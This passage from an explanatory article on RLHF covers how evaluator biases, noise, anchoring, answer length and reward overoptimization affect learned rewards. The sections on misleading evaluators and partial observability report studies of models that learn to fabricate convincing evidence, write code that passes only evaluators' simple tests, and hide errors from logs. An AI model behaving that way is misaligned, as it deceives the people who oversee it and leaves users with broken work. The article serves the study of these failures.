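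The decision-quality model predicts individual choices better than the other model, but neither predicts them well. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the decision-quality model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, so a wrong model of the evaluator was good enough in this game when there were enough labels.

However, Knox and colleagues collected some of the preferences specifically to help the sum-of-rewards model, and without them the model led to policies worse than acting at random. One reason is that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. The same labels therefore fit both a penalty of 1 per step, which makes a driver hurry to the goal, and a bonus of 1 per step, which makes the driver avoid it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*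 (2023) studies the related error of reading judgments about decision quality as if they were judgments about total reward.

A more accurate model of people doesn't always give better results. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two assumptions about how people give demonstrations. A literal person pursues the reward, with Boltzmann noise, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that teach an observer what the reward is. If grass and pavement are both allowed, a literal person may walk on either, but a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

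Milli and Dragan proved that, under mild assumptions, treating a literal person as pedagogic is never better than treating a pedagogic person as literal. They also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with three colors of tile. Each color could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and also earned the learner's points.

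As expected, the program that assumed teaching did worse with people who weren't trying to teach. It also did slightly worse with people who were, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations, that mix of people lowered the accuracy of the program that assumed teaching to 90 percent and hardly affected the program that assumed literal behavior. The program that assumed teaching would still have been ahead at 90 percent, so the mix explains only part of the result. Real people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways, which did less harm to the program with the simpler noise model.

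Milli and Dragan then gave the program a more accurate model, which mixed literal and pedagogic behavior. This model predicted people's actions far better but didn't improve the inferred rewards. They also constructed a small example in which the model that predicts actions better is less accurate about goals. It assigns nine recorded actions four times the probability that the other model does, but it assigns the right set of goals a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other. (The paper misprints an exponent in the calculation of the second number.) The better predictor treats an ambiguous action as equally likely under both goals, while the other happens to treat it as more likely under the goal that was more often correct. A developer who chooses a model of evaluators by how well it predicts their behavior may therefore choose one that infers their goals less accurately.

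Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. When they displayed each clip's total reward or decision quality to groups of about 40 people, participants' choices moved toward whichever number they saw. This shows that people can be influenced, but a developer who knew these numbers wouldn't need the labels.

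Training people to use one of the two rules also worked, with ten people per group. Training on the sum-of-rewards rule carried over to a new game, but training on decision quality didn't, perhaps because participants found it tiring. The wording of the question had a small effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly toward the sum-of-rewards rule, but asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect.

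Labels that fit the assumed model better usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. Participants trained in the sum-of-rewards rule followed it more closely, but the program learned worse rewards from their labels in the original game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule's ambiguity, which remains even when labels follow the rule more closely.

### How far the results apply to text

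Most of the simulated biases concern planning, so they matter less when evaluators compare two finished answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step, so the difference between judging outcomes and judging decisions largely disappears. That difference may return as developers train models on longer tasks.

The benefit of fitting β also carries over only partly to ordinary reward models for text, because they absorb β into the scale of their scores. The gridworld studies instead fix the possible sizes of the rewards in advance. Fitting β can still help a developer who combines feedback from sources with different noise levels, such as experts and crowd workers.

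Text evaluators can also depart from the noise model in ways that these simulations leave out. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. The survey also cites a proof that, when evaluators have different preferences, pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers.

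*PRISM-X* (2026) compared the choices of human and simulated chatbot users and found that the two groups had similar biases in some respects but not in others. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a user would rank an answer best by about 15 percent, with a similar effect in both groups. Both groups also favored sycophantic answers to a similar degree. But the simulated users were influenced much more by an answer's position on the screen, and less by whether the chatbot tried to build a relationship with them. A developer therefore needs human labels to find out which biases a simulation reproduces accurately.

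## What happens to a tolerable error when a model is optimized against the reward?

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimizing a policy for high scores favors both kinds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Few ordinary answers contain apologies, so this error would barely affect a test on pairs of ordinary answers, but a policy can exploit it by apologizing in every answer.

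### What optimization amplifies

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives an exact condition for when optimization makes a feature more common. RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. The penalty has weight 1/η, so a larger optimization strength η pushes the policy harder toward high scores. If the policy can learn any distribution of answers, the best solution for a given prompt is

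π_η(y) = π₀(y) × e^(η r(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) is its score, and Z is the average of e^(ηr) under the starting policy. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let g be any feature of an answer, such as its length, or 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. Write E₀ for an average under the starting policy and E_η for one under the optimized policy. The optimized average of g is E₀[g e^(ηr)] / Z. Subtracting the starting average gives

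E_η[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g e^(ηr)] − E₀[g] E₀[e^(ηr)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, e^(ηr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov₀, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together among the starting policy's answers. Optimization therefore raises a feature exactly when the feature has positive covariance with the exponentially weighted reward. For example, if careful answers also tend to be formal, rewarding care makes answers more formal, even if the reward model doesn't favor formality directly.

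Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats N − 1 others with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner, so

E_N[g] − E₀[g] = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely as before, while an answer at the median is almost never selected.

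When η is small, e^(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, and the feature's average changes by about η × Cov₀(g, r). A yes-or-no feature then becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average. But under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most, and the direction of the change can reverse.

Suppose half of the starting policy's answers contain a made-up citation. The reward model gives every honest answer a score of 1. It gives 0 to 99 percent of the answers with made-up citations, but mistakenly gives 5 to the other 1 percent. When an honest answer is paired with one that has a made-up citation, the reward model therefore ranks the honest answer first 99 percent of the time.

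| Answers drawn (N) | Chosen answer has a made-up citation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A developer who tested only best-of-10 would conclude that the reward model nearly eliminates made-up citations. Training with a KL penalty has the same problem, because the share falls to 40 percent at η = 0.5 but reaches 97 percent at η = 2.

### A bias and a random error of the same size

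Suppose that quality q and a favored feature f are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Because of a bias in the labels, the reward model scores each answer as q + 0.5f.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so best-of-100 with a perfect reward model would give an expected quality of 2.51. The biased scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118, so the highest one averages 2.80. Quality contributes 1 of the 1.25 units of variance, so on average it makes up 80 percent of a high score, which gives an expected quality of 2.24. The other 0.56 comes from 0.5f, so the expected value of f is 1.12.

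The bias reduces the gain in quality by about 11 percent. A random scoring error with the same spread as 0.5f would reduce it by exactly as much, but the bias also raises f. If f is harmless, treating the bias as noise is adequate here. If each unit of f lowers true value by c, the chosen answer is worth 2.24 − 1.12c more than an average one. The gain is halved when c = 1 and gone when c = 2. Above that, the chosen answer is worse than one picked at random.

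The covariance rule explains this threshold. The true value, q − cf, is a feature of the answer, and its covariance with the score is 1 − 0.5c, which is negative when c exceeds 2, however many answers are drawn. Drawing more answers increases the gain when c is below 2 and the loss when c is above 2.

A developer could notice such a harmful feature in advance, because the reward model orders most ordinary pairs incorrectly when c is above 2. A feature is harder to catch if it does little harm at ordinary levels and more at extreme ones. For example, a style can be too plain or too ornate. Suppose the true value is q − f². The same reward model then orders about 75 percent of ordinary pairs correctly.

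| Answers drawn (N) | Average score of chosen answer | True value above an average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | −0.19 |

The score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at around 50 answers and eventually falls below its starting level.

### When errors can be extreme

Huge errors are extremely rare when errors follow a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

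Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and the chance of an error above t is about 1/t³. About one answer in 1,000 is overrated by more than 10. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, only about one answer in 10²³ has a quality above 10. An answer that scores above 10 therefore almost certainly does so because of a large error, and its quality is probably close to average. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, the expected quality of answers scoring above a cutoff returns to the starting average as the cutoff rises, so even an independent error can erase the whole gain.

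A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. In the same example, one answer in a billion is overrated by more than 1,000. A policy that produces such answers 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.15. If it instead produces answers overrated by more than a million, it needs to do so only once in 100,000 times to gain at least as much, and the divergence is 0.0003. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, expected quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

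Best-of-N offers some protection because it can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was before selection. With N = 100, a one-in-a-billion answer has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being chosen. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones. The result limits how large the reward can become, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen answers are good.

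Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly. If a language model produced the best text from this search in 1 percent of its outputs, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

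Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every quality level. But only answers with quality between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated mediocre answers. Their expected quality approaches 1, the top of that range, instead of rising without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but its own formulas imply 1.)

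Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both groups are normally distributed, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a wider spread. Best-of-N then improves at first, but eventually it almost always picks a wrong answer. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

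N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, this happens at about 3,000 answers when the averages differ by 2, and at about 7 answers when the averages differ by 1. An error that is equally likely to raise or lower a score can therefore do serious damage if it is larger for bad answers than for good ones.

### Overoptimization in language models

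The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

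The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score's change:

Best-of-N: d(a − k d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − k log d)

The constants a and k depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2k), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

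Independent normal error can't explain the fall. With such error, the gold score would remain a fixed share of the smaller model's score, as in the example with q and f, so the two would rise together. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length in answers that are already too long. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depend on quality, because features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse.

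The labels in this experiment contained no errors, since the response that the gold model scored higher always won. Overoptimization can therefore happen even with perfectly consistent evaluators, and any bias that evaluators share adds to it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the difference between what evaluators choose and what people want.

More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined how much optimization a given dataset can support. According to its theory, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The theory accounts for Bradley-Terry noise but not for a shared bias, which extra comparisons would reproduce.

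*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to the policy's answers drifting away from those the reward model was trained on. It shows that standard RLHF may not find the best policy even with unlimited training data. Its method repeatedly refits the reward model to suit the current policy, which led to a higher final reward without new labels.

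Accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore only weakly predicts the effect of optimization. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some wrong rankings help during training. Measures that weighted errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but their correlation with performance could still be weak.

### Evaluators who become easier to mislead

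In the analysis so far, evaluators keep the same habits while the policy changes. But training the policy can also change how often evaluators are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with a reading task and a programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

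Wen and colleagues used two reward models for reading, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
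|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the reading task, evaluators rejected most wrong answers before RLHF and approved most of them afterward. Their error rate on wrong answers therefore rose above one half, and random label errors leave the majority right only when the rate is below that. Collecting more such labels on the trained model's wrong answers would make the mistake look more certain.

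The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models', so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests the problem came from the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The effect may differ in size in other settings, because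 the models had only about 7 billion parameters, the time limits were tight, and the programming reward was designed to copy a weakness of the evaluators.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

More time doesn't help evaluators who can't see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes evaluators who are Boltzmann-rational but judge what they believe happened instead of what did happen. In one example, an AI assistant installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, skip it, or run it with error messages hidden. If the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

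Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, skipping it 0, a visible failure −3 and a hidden failure −4. A hidden failure is worse because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If installation succeeds half the time, installing normally is worth 1 on average and hiding errors only 0.5. But if the evaluator thinks an empty log has a probability h of concealing a failure rather than a skipped installation, they value it at −4h. When h is below 75 percent, this is higher than the −3 they give a visible failure, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

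Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of only two ways to fail when each outcome always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best to evaluators isn't truly optimal, and the optimal policy doesn't look best, then the first policy makes evaluators overestimate its results more than the optimal policy would, sacrifices real value to stop them from underestimating its results, or does both. The paper calls the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. An assistant overjustifies when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove it did the work.

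These failures persist with unlimited labels, because the labels accurately record how good the behavior looks to the evaluators. In four simulated settings where standard RLHF failed, adding a correct model of the evaluators' beliefs led to the optimal policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors, because the labels were compatible with rewards that favor hiding errors even when the beliefs were known.

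## Does anchoring average out?

Optimization amplifies a bias when the reward model has learned to link it to a feature of the answers. Anchoring, the influence of whatever an evaluator saw first, often isn't linked to any such feature, but this depends on the anchor. The anchor can be the previous item in a labeling session, the position of an answer in a pair, or a score or suggestion that the evaluator sees before judging.

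| Anchor | With randomization | Without randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Previous item | Becomes noise if each evaluator gets a separate order | Evaluators repeat each other's errors |
| Position in the pair | Becomes noise | Favors whichever system fills the better position |
| Score or suggestion | Usually stays a bias, because the suggestion depends on the item | Labels move toward the suggestion |

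### The previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked in existing datasets for an effect of the previous item on how annotators judged the next one. In one dataset, online workers scored machine translations in sets of 100, with at least 15 workers per set. Among reliable workers, a previous score that was one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. This effect was about three times as strong in the first third of a set as in the last third. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, the increase was 0.19 standard deviations.

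The direction of anchoring varies with the task. When workers judged which of two events happened first, reliable workers had 43 percent lower odds of giving an answer if they had just given it. They may have expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black.

Averaging over workers didn't remove anchoring from the translation scores, because everyone saw the sentences in the same order. With one worker per sentence, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. The gap was still 0.12 when the scores of 15 workers were averaged. If each worker had seen a separate random order, the gap due to any one worker's order would have been about 0.012, because each worker contributes only a fifteenth of the average. Mathur and colleagues recommend separate orders because they turn the bias into independent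 noise.

Showing every worker the translations in the same order does less harm to a reward model than to the individual scores, provided that the order is random. A translation that happens to follow a bad one loses points regardless of its own features, so these errors average out with more translations, though not with more workers per translation.

Evaluators' judgments also drift over a session. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 44,550 labels from 908 people, who each judged up to 50 tweets. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Fatigue or boredom may explain the drift. Each batch was in random order, so the drift didn't favor any kind of tweet. But some labeling systems use a model to choose which items come next. If such a system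 showed borderline tweets first and routine ones last, evaluators would judge the borderline ones more strictly.

The effect of order can also depend on an item's quality. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022), 240 workers each scored five items one at a time, and together they covered all 120 possible orders. Workers kept their early scores close together, which lowers the score of an excellent item that comes first and raises the score of a poor one. Suppose the first score is only half as far from the middle of the scale as it should be, and the other four are accurate. Over many random orders, the differences between the items' average scores shrink by 10 percent but the ranking stays the same, so the effect resembles carelessness. Wang and Pananjady point out that randomization can't remove the bias from a single competition, which has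 only one order. The same is true of a single preference label.

When an evaluator compares two answers, a strict mood cancels out because it affects both equally. But an evaluator who expects the winners to alternate might still choose the answer on the left after several wins for the one on the right. If the software places answers at random, this habit adds random noise, just as accidental clicks would.

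Earlier items can influence AI judges too. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) cites experiments in which earlier ratings and relevance scores shifted a language model's later ones. A developer can avoid this by giving the judge each item in a fresh context, which is impossible with people.

### The position of an answer in a pair

People seem to have only a weak preference for one position. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people usually compared each pair of answers. The second answer won 41.6 percent of the time and the first 36.5 percent, with no clear winner in the rest. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the evaluators favored whatever they read last or stronger models wrote more of the second answers. If position explains the whole gap, it shifts the log-odds by roughly 0.13, about a sixth of the 0.8 shift in the earlier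 example of an evaluator who favors the first answer.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, repeated 10 percent of its comparisons with the answers swapped. On average, the human evaluators and the AI evaluator each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90 percent of the time. Position bias can account for only part of the changed verdicts, since random slips also change verdicts.

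If the newer model's answer always came second, a bonus of 0.13 would give that model 53 percent of the wins in evenly matched pairs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of variation from a real but weak preference. If someone picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn that A is somewhat better. It shouldn't learn from choices that change with the order or the wording, but a developer can't tell the two cases apart without randomizing how the answers are presented.

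AI judges can have much stronger position biases. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. On average, the models agreed with people 63.0 percent of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3 percent when it came second. The results for summaries of Reddit posts include much larger effects than these averages suggest.

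| Judge | Preferred summary first | Preferred summary second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.5% | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 58.4% | 85.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4% | 80.7% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71.5% | 62.4% | 66.9% |

Of the 22 combinations of judge and dataset with usable results, agreement was higher with the preferred answer second in 13 and with it first in nine. He and colleagues suggest that judges favor the second answer because it is closer to the instruction to choose, but this doesn't explain the nine. The direction of the bias depends on the judge and the task, so a developer can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

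Randomizing the order turns even a strong position bias into noise, but the developer then needs more labels. Suppose all the pairs of summaries differ equally in quality. Llama-3.1-70B's results then imply a bonus of 1.84 in log-odds for the second position and an underlying preference of 0.87 for the summary that people preferred. With random order, the fitted difference falls to 0.43, and the developer needs about four times as many labels as without the bias to be equally sure which summary is better.

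Most of the errors probably affect close comparisons. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reported that GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer and ChatGPT the second. Swapping the answers was most likely to change GPT-4's verdict when the answers had similar scores. A wrong label also does the least harm in those cases.

Scoring each answer separately removes position from the task. He and colleagues found that judges agreed with people more when scoring answers separately than when comparing them, for every judge and dataset they reported.

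### Scores and suggestions shown beforehand

Shuffling the items doesn't average out anchoring if the anchor depends on the item. Suppose a labeling tool fills in a draft label from an AI model. Every evaluator then sees the same draft for the same item, whatever the order, and the drafts contain the model's usual errors.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 people, who labeled themes in quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, people confirmed 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 assigned. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, they confirmed 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share that all five people confirmed rose from 8 percent without suggestions to 38 percent when the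 labels were already highlighted.

Much of the high agreement here came from people seeing the same suggestions, so it is weaker evidence than usual that the labels are reliable. The suggestions also made the AI models look better. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4 with the F1 score, which is 1 if a model assigns all the right labels and no wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions instead. The suggestions may have helped some people notice themes they would otherwise have missed, but labels influenced by a model can't serve as an independent test of it.

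The same problem can arise when there is a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. People who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong had no lasting effect on later judgments, so first impressions mattered less than having to correct errors.

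Suggestions can still improve labels overall. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw a model's suggestions corrected many of its mistakes and labeled more accurately than those who worked without them. But the 2025 study by Beck and colleagues cites earlier evidence that people's errors are more systematic and less random when they start from draft labels than when they work unaided. A developer who prefills labels may therefore get fewer errors, but the remaining ones are less likely to average out.

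### AI judges that see an earlier score

When an AI system revises an answer, the judge's prompt may still contain the previous draft's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects scoring, using eight judges, 20 fixed texts and 185,271 valid judgments. One version of the prompt contained only the text and the scoring rules. A second also said that the text was a revision. A third added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers chose at random between 0 and 3.99. The scale ran from 0 to 5, and a text needed 4 to pass.

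The full set of additions lowered the average score from seven of the eight judges. The table shows four of the eight.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | No clear change |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may react differently.

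In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no additions to the prompt, 4.80 with a note calling the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full version, which also included the earlier score and the attempt number. The note therefore accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.64-point drop. The rest can't be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the attempt number was added at the same time.

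In that test, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The effect seems to come more from the information that the text had already failed than from the score itself. On a summarization task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27, as ordinary anchoring would predict.

The earlier scores were random, but their effect didn't average out because all of them were below the pass mark. If every answer came with such a score, much of the shift would cancel in comparisons. In practice, only revised answers would have an earlier score, so a judge like GPT-4.1 could score them about 0.4 points lower than equally good first drafts. A reward model trained on the judge's labels could then learn to penalize whatever distinguishes revised answers.

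A wrong label can mislead a judge too. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify 219 business messages, and adding a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Telling the model to ignore the earlier information prevented this loss, but it didn't reduce the drop in scores on the summarization task. Deleting the earlier score or label from the prompt is more reliable.

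### When the noise model fits

Of the three biases, anchoring is the best candidate for the noise model, because the developer controls many of the anchors. The software can give each evaluator a separate random order, randomize which answer comes first, and hide earlier scores and suggestions. The remaining order effects then don't consistently favor any feature of the answers. The developer can't separate length or agreement from an answer, because they are part of its text.

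The main exception is an anchor that every evaluator shares and that shuffling can't remove, such as a worked example in the labeling instructions or part of the user's question. In the earlier inflation example, if the 9 percent forecast appears in the user's question, the reward model also receives it as input and can learn to favor answers close to it.

Adding more evaluators won't expose an anchor they share. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI models, accounts for shared bias by treating each judgment as a mixture of real evidence and a shift caused by that bias. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust AI judges toward their consensus, but acknowledge that the consensus will reflect any bias most of the judges share.

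Inconsistent answers aren't necessarily random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent evaluators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the least consistent evaluators also tend to err in the same direction, randomizing the order can't remove that bias.

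## Does a preference for long answers average out?

A preference for long answers is the clearest case in which the noise model fails. Shuffling can't turn this preference into noise because length, unlike most anchors, is part of the text that the reward model reads. Two answers to the same question almost always differ in length, so the reward model can learn something about this preference from nearly every label. A policy can also lengthen an answer far more easily than it can make the answer more accurate.

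### When the longer answer is better

Part of the preference is justified. An answer that explains why reheating doesn't make leftover rice safe is longer and more useful than one that says "throw it away". *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five AI judges pairs in which the longer answer was more complete. All five preferred it, in 88 to 100 percent of cases. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that splits a judge's preferences into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. The analysis attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the amount of information.

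Preference labels show only the total effect of length. Suppose 100 extra words add 0.8 to an answer's log-odds of winning. This could be purely the evaluators' taste for long answers, or it could include some real value from the extra words.

| True value of 100 words | Evaluators' extra taste | Error if left alone | Error if the developer removes the whole effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
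| 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

The labels are the same in every row. Removing the whole effect of length helps only when taste accounts for more than half of it, and otherwise the correction does more harm than the bias. The true value of extra length also varies between questions. Extra words add nothing when the question asks for Australia's capital, but installation instructions may need them. A correction that is right on average can therefore penalize useful detail in one answer and leave padding rewarded in another.

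### How much of RLHF was length in 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. In WebGPT, a set of general questions, people labeled the answers. In Stack, a set of technical questions, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a set of conversations, a model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply.

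Answers became longer in all three cases, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Singhal and colleagues then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

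| Dataset | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2 percent figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15 percent.

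The AI judges that decided the win rates may favor length themselves, but that can't fully explain the success of the length-only reward. On RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 52 percent of comparisons. The policy trained on length won 64 percent with shorter answers, averaging 98 tokens rather than 117. Without a KL penalty, the length-only reward won only 51 percent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

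They also tried removing pairs from the training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than even the starting model and beat the ordinary RLHF policy in 57 percent of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

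### Taking length out of a comparison

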